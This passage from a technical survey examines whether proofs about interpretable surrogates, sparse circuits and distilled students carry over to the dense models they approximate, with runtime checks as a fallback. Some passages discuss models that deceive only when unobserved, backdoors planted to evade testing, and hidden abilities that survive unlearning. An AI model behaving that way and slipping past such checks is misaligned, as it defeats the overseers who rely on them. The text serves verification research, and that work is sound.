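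Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was widest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that seems to copy such names reduced agreement on them to 75 percent in Java and as little as 61 percent in other languages.

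Fitting the simplification to a wider range of data might narrow these gaps but would not necessarily close them, because a feature can account for little of the variation in the activations and still determine the answer on unusual inputs. Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

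### Circuits that fail on variants of a task

Later work found similar failures in much larger models. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject but not the task. They then extracted a circuit from each variant and tested it on the others.

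The faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit gives the right answer as large an advantage over a wrong one as the full model does, and 0 if that advantage is no larger than in a model with every connection ablated. A circuit counts as transferring to another variant if it scores about as well there as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
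|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. In the box task, the prompt lists several objects and their boxes, then asks about one of the objects. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a circuit extracted from questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A person would call these the same task, and a domain described only as "questions about boxes" would include both.

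Testing on more varied data does not fully solve this, because one circuit can contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues extracted a circuit from an equal mixture of addition and box prompts, and it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit from boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks rely on different parts of the model. A high score for the combined circuit would not have shown this. Rai and colleagues instead group prompts by which connections matter for each one and extract a separate circuit for each group. The groups are only hypotheses about mechanisms, but they could help divide a domain into parts that each need their own bound.

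*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the same weakness in image models, where a circuit extracted from photographs of crocodiles on land may do poorly on crocodiles in water. It gives provable stability guarantees for circuit discovery and reports that the resulting circuits also did better on unfamiliar images. That improvement is an experimental finding that the proof does not cover.

More encouragingly, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that attention patterns on familiar data predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar data. In one experiment, models whose attention followed the hierarchical structure of a sentence also tended to use that structure when forming new kinds of question. Ablation tests in that setting didn't change behaviour on unfamiliar data, so the attention pattern indicated the rule but apparently wasn't part of how the model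 carried it out. Such patterns can help researchers decide what to test, but they don't give an upper bound on how often the predictions fail.

### Equal outputs from different mechanisms

A surrogate that matched the dense model's outputs on every input of interest could still compute them differently. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. In their example, researchers search an interpretable surrogate for a circuit that produces deception and find none. They can report that the surrogate seems to have no such circuit, but the dense model may compute the same outputs in another way and have one. Barez and colleagues consider such a finding far from a useful guarantee where safety is at stake.

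A surrogate may also contain features and circuits that the dense model lacks. This error is easier to catch than an omission, because researchers can look for the circuit's counterpart in the dense model and intervene on it.

Barez and colleagues suggest testing surrogates with interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs. Sutter and colleagues used these swaps to compare networks with algorithms, and here the surrogate takes the place of the algorithm. In the quote task, for example, the tester sets the surrogate's quote-type channel to its value on a prompt with the other kind of quote, makes the matching swap in the dense model, and checks that the two models' scores still differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

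A swap has an advantage over an ablation because each swapped value is one that the model produces on some input. However, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of prompts, so 1,280 prompts give about 1.6 million ordered pairs for each channel. The choice of pairs matters too. Gao and colleagues point out that if both prompts in every pair use the same variable name, swaps will never reveal the part of a circuit that copies the name.

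A better way to test for missing mechanisms is to keep the part of the dense model's activations that corresponds to the surrogate and replace the remainder with the remainder from another prompt. If the output changes, the dense model is using information that the surrogate does not account for. This test is close to the causal scrubbing condition that Gao and colleagues found hard to satisfy. The test cannot detect a mechanism that is inactive on both prompts. To catch a model that deceives people only when it finds evidence that nobody is checking its work, the tester has to include such evidence in at least one of the prompts.

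Barez and colleagues propose also using interchange interventions as a training objective, to build more faithful surrogates. Gao and colleagues' hybrid runs pass one prompt's activations between two models. Interchange training would also combine activations from two prompts, and would penalise the surrogate whenever the combined runs disagreed. This would give more reason to trust claims about how the dense model works, although the training loss would again be an average over the chosen pairs.

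The result of such a test may not hold for new inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) warns that a variable found on a narrow set of inputs may exist only on those inputs, and that more powerful methods of finding variables are more likely to overfit. It also cites work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. This is another reason to prefer simple bridges.

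Barez and colleagues also call for a theoretical limit on how much two models' internal computations can differ, given how well one reconstructs the other. Such a limit would have to take into account how well one model reconstructs the other's internal activations, and probably the effects of interventions too, because agreement between outputs alone could not establish it.

### Abilities that a student does not inherit

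Distillation can leave out something the teacher has but does not show. Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) showed this with abilities that developers had tried to remove. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an "oracle" with the same architecture on the English text alone. They then trained two students to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

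Both students came to match the oracle almost perfectly, so on these texts neither seemed to know Korean. Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The result was the same when the hidden ability was multiplication and division and the visible one was addition and subtraction.

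The two students had nearly the same outputs but different latent abilities. A surrogate trained only on those outputs would therefore look much the same whichever student it imitated, and studying it could not show which student still had traces of Korean.

In practice, developers have no oracle to imitate, so they use unlearning methods that suppress an ability directly. Lee and colleagues applied three of these methods to the bilingual model and distilled each result into a student with random starting weights. The students behaved much like their teachers but relearned Korean more slowly. This helps a developer who deploys the student, but it is a problem for someone who deploys the teacher and inspects the student, because the deployed model retains a hidden ability that the inspected model lacks.

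The amount a student inherits depends on how much of the teacher's weights it keeps. Lee and colleagues also started students from the weights of a suppressed model, $\theta$, after shrinking them and mixing in random noise $N$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 towards 1 damages the original weights more, so the student needs more training to recover and becomes more resistant to relearning. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the compute. A surrogate made by pruning a dense model may therefore keep more of the dense model's hidden abilities than one distilled from random weights. However, the students in these experiments had the same architecture as their teachers, so how much a sparse student would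 inherit is unknown. Bridges might also help preserve hidden abilities, because they require the surrogate to reproduce activations, where traces of a suppressed ability may remain.

A proof about a fixed model's outputs on a stated domain remains valid even if the model has a hidden ability, as long as the bound on $\varepsilon$ holds there. The ability becomes a problem when prompts outside the domain trigger it, or when someone trains the model further, since the bound describes only the model before that training.

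Lee and colleagues could test for Korean because they knew what to look for. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours that no feasible amount of testing will detect. Training a surrogate on such a model's answers and examining the surrogate is a form of testing, so it cannot be relied on to reveal those behaviours.

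## Changing the deployed model so that the proof applies to it

The gap between a surrogate and a dense model matters only if the dense model is the one in use. A developer can rebuild part of the dense model so that a verifier can handle it, deploy the surrogate instead, or run both and let the surrogate override the dense model. These options avoid the transfer problem, but they reduce accuracy, slow the system down or change the original model's behaviour.

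### Direct proofs, stand-ins and installed programs

Somani distinguishes three settings for verifying a circuit. In direct verification, the solver receives an exact encoding of the circuit itself. That worked for the quote circuit in the 8,000-parameter model.

Surrogate-mediated verification is for circuits that are too hard to encode. A small network $S$ stands in for the circuit $C$, and a short program $P$ serves as a readable description of $S$. Write $d_C(x)$ and $d_S(x)$ for the choices that the circuit and the small network make on input $x$. The argument then has two links:

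$$\forall x \in D:\ d_S(x) = d_C(x) \quad\text{and}\quad P(x) = d_S(x).$$

If both hold on the whole domain, the program gives the circuit's choice on every input in it.

In verified distillation, Somani replaces part of an attention head with a short program, which the model runs whenever it processes text. The program therefore doesn't have to faithfully describe anything else.

### The search for an exact sparse circuit

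Somani turned to verified distillation after failing to find small circuits that already did their tasks perfectly in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The two tasks were closing a quotation and choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. In each round, Somani selected a circuit using the prompts seen so far and tested it once on fresh prompts, which were then added to those used for selection in the next round.

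| Prompts used for selection | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The last bracket circuit made no mistakes, but it had 340 connections and kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it barely simplified the model. The last quote circuit had only 17 connections but got one prompt wrong. Both tasks call for the same algorithm, finding the opening mark and copying its type, so Somani attributes the difference to how the dense model happens to distribute the two behaviours rather than to the difficulty of the tasks.

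Somani stopped searching, took all 1,280 prompts from the last round as the domain, and set out to build a circuit that was exact on them. This left no fresh prompts to test whether the result generalises.

### Building a circuit that a solver can check

Attention and normalisation are particularly hard for a solver to handle in a transformer, because attention multiplies queries by keys and normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the input. Somani's starting model already used simpler functions for other operations. It computed attention weights with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax that makes many weights exactly zero, and its MLPs used a piecewise-linear relative of ReLU.

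Somani first removed normalisation by gradually replacing the varying divisor in each of the 25 normalisation layers with a constant over 5,000 steps of further training. This made each layer a fixed linear map that could be merged into the weights after it. The loss rose by only 0.0087 nats per token.

Without the final normalisation, robustness takes one line of arithmetic. Each quote mark's score is now a linear function of the final activations. Let $m$ be the lead of the right mark $y$ over the wrong mark $t$, and let $u_y$ and $u_t$ be their read-out weights. Changing every activation by up to $\eta$ can reduce the lead by at most $\eta\,\|u_y - u_t\|_1$, where the norm adds up the absolute differences between the weights. The choice therefore cannot change as long as

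$$\eta < \frac{m}{\|u_y - u_t\|_1}.$$

Somani had earlier designed a normalisation layer for verification, with mixed results. In one retrained copy of the small model, the verifier could not prove robustness for 64 of the 128 inputs to each task, though it found no violation. A version with no normalisation passed on every input.

The second step replaced the attention patterns of the two heads in the selected quote circuit. For each head, Somani searched for a short program that computes where to attend using only the identities and positions of tokens. The head still copies information through learned linear maps, but it no longer multiplies queries by keys, and its attention pattern is constant on any one prompt.

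The model then needed more training to work well with the programs, and this was the hardest part. Two runs of 10,000 steps on the whole model did not reach perfect agreement. A later run got every prompt right, but Somani could then delete both programs without changing any of the model's answers. The model already had a backup route for closing quotations before this training, since it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly when Somani deleted the same two heads. Training had extended that route to the other 24 prompts.

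The third step was to freeze everything except the linear maps inside the program heads. Let $\theta$ be the frozen weights, $\phi$ the trainable ones and $\phi_0$ their values before training. Write $M^{-}$ for the model with the program heads deleted. Deleting them also removes everything that $\phi$ contributes, so

$$M^{-}_{\theta,\phi}(x) = M^{-}_{\theta,\phi_0}(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

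The choice of trainable weights prevents training from creating a new way around the programs, whereas a penalty in the training loss could only have discouraged it. The old backup route remains and still covers exactly 1,256 prompts.

After this training, the model was right on all 1,280 prompts. One of the two program heads was unnecessary, which left a circuit with three connections: from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to the remaining program head, and from that head to the scores. Gao and colleagues' sparse quote circuit has a similar outline.

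Somani proved all four properties of this circuit on the full list, including robustness to changes of 0.01. Because the attention pattern is fixed for each prompt, the verifier could reduce the circuit to exact arithmetic on fractions, with no search. The proofs took 67 seconds in total. An earlier, more general encoding took about 494 seconds just to set up the problem for one prompt.

### What the changes cost and what the proof covers

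Adding the programs raised the model's perplexity on web text from 24.67 to 25.57. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) The starting model was already worse than Somani's ordinary GPT-2 baseline, which had a loss of 3.134 nats, or a perplexity of about 23.0. The final perplexity is 11 percent above that baseline. Sparsemax and the new MLP function caused more than half of the added loss, and normalisation caused less than a tenth. The overall increase is moderate, but the proof covers only one narrow task, and Somani did not test the model on broader benchmarks.

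The proof also covers only the three-connection circuit, while the rest of the altered model still runs and affects the scores. Somani checked the choice of quote mark in the full model by running it on every prompt in the list, which is feasible only because the list is short. The other properties do not carry over to the full model as easily. Within the circuit, each connection is necessary for 640 prompts, but deleting both program heads from the full model changes only 24 answers, because the backup route preserves the others.

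The proof also does not show how the original model closes quotations. Somani says that the verified object was constructed and that the original attention heads may not have followed the program at all. The result covers only one of the two tasks, since Somani left building a bracket circuit for later work.

### Testing a program against a stand-in

Somani tried the surrogate-mediated setting on two circuits derived from Gao and colleagues' sparse models. For each circuit, Somani fitted a small ReLU network to a table of the circuit's outputs and searched for a short program made of parts such as counters, toggles and thresholds. A solver then searched a bounded domain for any input on which the program and the network disagreed.

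The three-symbol input `!"!` refuted the quote program. The circuit and its stand-in both output a single quote, while the program output a double quote. The program's answer looks correct for the task, so the program seems to have described the circuit's intended behavior rather than its actual behavior. For the bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that the program and the network agreed on every input in the domain.

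This method leaves the model unchanged, and a wrong explanation can fail quickly. But a successful proof is about the small network, and it extends to the circuit only on inputs where someone has checked that the two agree. The transfer problem therefore remains for any domain too large to list.

### Deploying the student

If the surrogate is good enough to use, the simplest solution is to deploy it. In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) built R4V, a tool that removes or shrinks layers of a trained network, trains the smaller network to imitate the original, and passes the result to a verifier. They note that the smaller network may not be equivalent to the original, but this does not affect the guarantee because the verifier checks the network that will be deployed.

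Their main example was DAVE-2, a network with 82,669 neurons that chooses a steering angle from a camera image. They wrote ten properties, each requiring the angle to stay within 10 degrees of the correct one under any small change to a particular image. On the original network, the verifier averaged 5.6 hours per property and returned "unknown" for all ten.

Shriver and colleagues then looked for a student with a mean squared error below 0.01 relative to the original and a verification time under three hours per property. They achieved this by removing two layers. The student's error was 0.003, and the verifier proved all ten properties in just under three hours each. This student still had 81,405 neurons, so a small change in architecture was enough to go from no proofs to ten. A far smaller student took only seconds to verify, but its error was 0.062. Three of the 16 students they tried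 met both limits.

Verification can also show that a student should not be deployed. The verifier reported 8 of 20 properties as true and 12 as false for a student of DroNet, a network that steers a drone and predicts collisions. A developer who switches to a student has to repeat any tests that gave confidence in the original.

### Students trained to be verifiable

R4V trains the student for accuracy and then tests whether a verifier can handle it. More recent methods train the student to be verifiable as well. The property to be proved is robustness, and the teacher is a network trained on images that an attack has altered to mislead it. Such teachers withstand known attacks fairly well, but verifiers can seldom prove that no other attack would succeed.

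Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train the student with the loss

$$(1-\alpha)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}}.$$

The first term trains the student to give an attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$ the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original image $x$. The second term is the loss for the worst scores that interval arithmetic allows over all permitted changes to the image, which favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. The student has the same architecture and size as the teacher.

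The table gives percentages of test images. An image counts as certified if a verifier proves that the student classifies it correctly under every permitted change.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Teacher under attack | Student under attack | Student certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7 | 79.2 | 72.4 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6 | 53.7 | 42.0 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
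| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8 | 40.1 | 33.2 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

Melis and colleagues estimated the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero, but they tried only ten images per teacher and could not verify any of them within 1,000 seconds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares teacher and student more fully, using a related method that matches the teacher's internal activations. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, with changes of up to 2/255, the verifier certified 1.2 percent for the teacher and 64.4 percent for the student. Ordinary accuracy on the full test set fell from 88.2 percent for the teacher to 81.6 percent for the student.

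For the smaller changes to CIFAR-10 images, a developer gives up seven to nine percentage points of accuracy to get proofs for about two thirds of the images. For the larger changes, the developer gives up 20 points and gets proofs for little more than a third. On TinyImageNet, accuracy falls by about seven points and the proofs cover only 28 percent of the images, even though the permitted changes are smaller still. The teacher helps only a little. Compared with the same training without a teacher, De Palma's method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.8 to 81.6 percent and certified accuracy from 63.5 to 64.4 percent. On a reduced-resolution version of the much larger ImageNet dataset, the students averaged 28.6 percent accuracy and 14.1 percent certified accuracy, which is too low for most uses.

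In a control experiment, Melis and colleagues trained a student to match the teacher on unaltered images only. The student was slightly more accurate than the teacher on those images, at 89.9 percent, but its accuracy under attack was 30.7 percent, compared with the teacher's 72.4 percent. With the larger changes, the student's accuracy under attack was 0.5 percent, compared with the teacher's 42.5 percent. Training the student to imitate the teacher on ordinary inputs did not transfer the teacher's robustness, and there is no reason to expect robustness to transfer more reliably from a verified student back to its teacher.

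### Checking the dense model's output as it runs

A developer who wants to keep the dense model can deploy it together with the surrogate. Suppose $f$ is the dense model, $g$ is the verified surrogate and $\lambda$ is the largest difference the developer will accept. The deployed system is then

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } |f(x) - g(x)| \le \lambda \text{ for every output,} \\ g(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

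The outputs of $h$ are always within $\lambda$ of those of $g$, so the margin rule applies to $h$ with $\varepsilon = \lambda$. The check enforces this limit on each input as it arrives, so nobody has to prove or estimate how far apart $f$ and $g$ are. The limit also holds for rare inputs and inputs chosen by an attacker. If a trigger phrase that no one knew about pushes the dense model's output outside the limit, the system discards that output.

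The guarantee applies to $h$, and the dense model itself is no safer than before. The guarantee is lost if someone switches off the check to save time or copies the dense model into another product.

If only one answer is acceptable, as with the two quote marks, the margin rule requires the surrogate's lead to exceed $2\lambda$. The combined system then always makes the surrogate's choice, so the developer might as well use the surrogate alone for that choice. The check is more useful when many outputs are safe and the dense model is better at picking a good one. Control problems are often like this, since many steering commands will keep a car on the road but some give a smoother ride.

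### A tested example from control

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, built such a system for neural controllers. They state that a safety proof for a simple program distilled from a network does not automatically apply to the network, so they used the program to guard the network.

The programs are very simple. One program for balancing a pendulum multiplies the angle by −12.05 and the angular velocity by −5.87, then adds the results to get the control command. To prove a program safe, a solver looks for a region of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe ones, and that the machine never leaves while the program controls it.

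At each step, the check uses a model of the machine's physics to predict the state that the network's command would lead to. If that state is inside the region, the machine executes the command. Otherwise, it executes the program's command instead. The machine starts inside the region and neither command can take it out, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

This check allows more than a limit on the difference between outputs would. The network can issue a command very different from the program's, as long as the next state is inside the region. A poor imitation therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee, though it may lead to more interruptions.

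Zhu and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each of 15 systems. The table shows five of the more demanding systems. The check prevented every unsafe run.

| System | Unsafe runs, network alone | Interventions with the check | Added running time | Steps to settle, network with check | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44 | 59 |
| Cart and pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
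| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The last two columns show why the network was worth keeping. The program alone was also safe, but it took longer to bring every system to a steady state, sometimes more than twice as long. The oscillator had by far the most interventions, but they affected less than 2 percent of its steps. About a quarter of these interventions were unnecessary because the network's command would have been safe.

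The guarantee depends on the physics model. If a real pendulum is heavier than the model assumes, the check predicts the wrong next state and the proof no longer applies. Zhu and colleagues can include bounded disturbances in the proof, and they can produce a new program when conditions change. Producing one for a pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier took 581 seconds, compared with at least 1,500 seconds to train a network of that size. The new program intervened 8,748 times over the 1,000 runs.

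### Limits set by proof and limits set by simulation

Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, tested a check much closer to the formula for $h$. It allows the network's command only if that command is within a fixed distance (0.59 for a quadcopter) of a verified linear controller's command. Across eight systems, 7.9 percent of runs were unsafe with the network alone, and none were unsafe in 1,000 runs per system with the check. The check added less than half as much running time as Zhu and colleagues' method and intervened less often.

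However, Shi and colleagues chose the distance by simulation. Their proof that the linear controller is safe uses a linear approximation of the physics and assumes that the machine follows each command exactly. It does not cover commands that are off by as much as 0.59, so the combined system's safety has been tested but not proved. If the 1,000 safe runs for each system were independent random draws, its failure rate would be below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. One could get a proof by verifying the linear controller again with an error of up to 0.59 added at every step, much as Geng and colleagues' action method does. The distance might then have to be smaller, which would mean more interventions.

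The check can also come from a source other than a distilled surrogate. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes how to derive conditions from a proven description of safe control and test a neural controller's commands against them, without examining the network's internals. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that does part of the proof at run time, verifying only the region that the machine could reach from its current state. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, the monitor kept the system safe with little added computation.

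### Speed and refusals in language models

These controllers have fallback programs that take almost no time to run, whereas a weight-sparse surrogate as capable as a dense language model would need far more computing power than that model. A surrogate for a narrow task could be smaller, but the system would still have to run two models on every prompt for that task.

The fallback is also less satisfactory. When the check rejects a token, the system can use the surrogate's token or refuse to answer. Hu and colleagues' closest surrogate chose a different token from its original at 9.2 percent of positions, so a check that required identical choices would intervene about nine times in a 100-token answer. If every intervention caused a refusal, the system would refuse almost every request that needed a long answer. Allowing larger differences would reduce refusals, but the surrogate would then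 have to satisfy the property by a larger margin.

Zhu and colleagues' more permissive check would avoid many of these interruptions, but it needs a model that predicts the consequences of each output. Equations of motion do this for a pendulum, but no comparable model exists for a conversation. The system also has to check whether an input is in the domain the proof covers. Zhu and colleagues' programs do this by testing a few inequalities, and they stop if no proven region contains the current state. For a domain such as "requests that might lead the model to deceive someone", the test would probably have to be another learned classifier, which would need its own guarantee.
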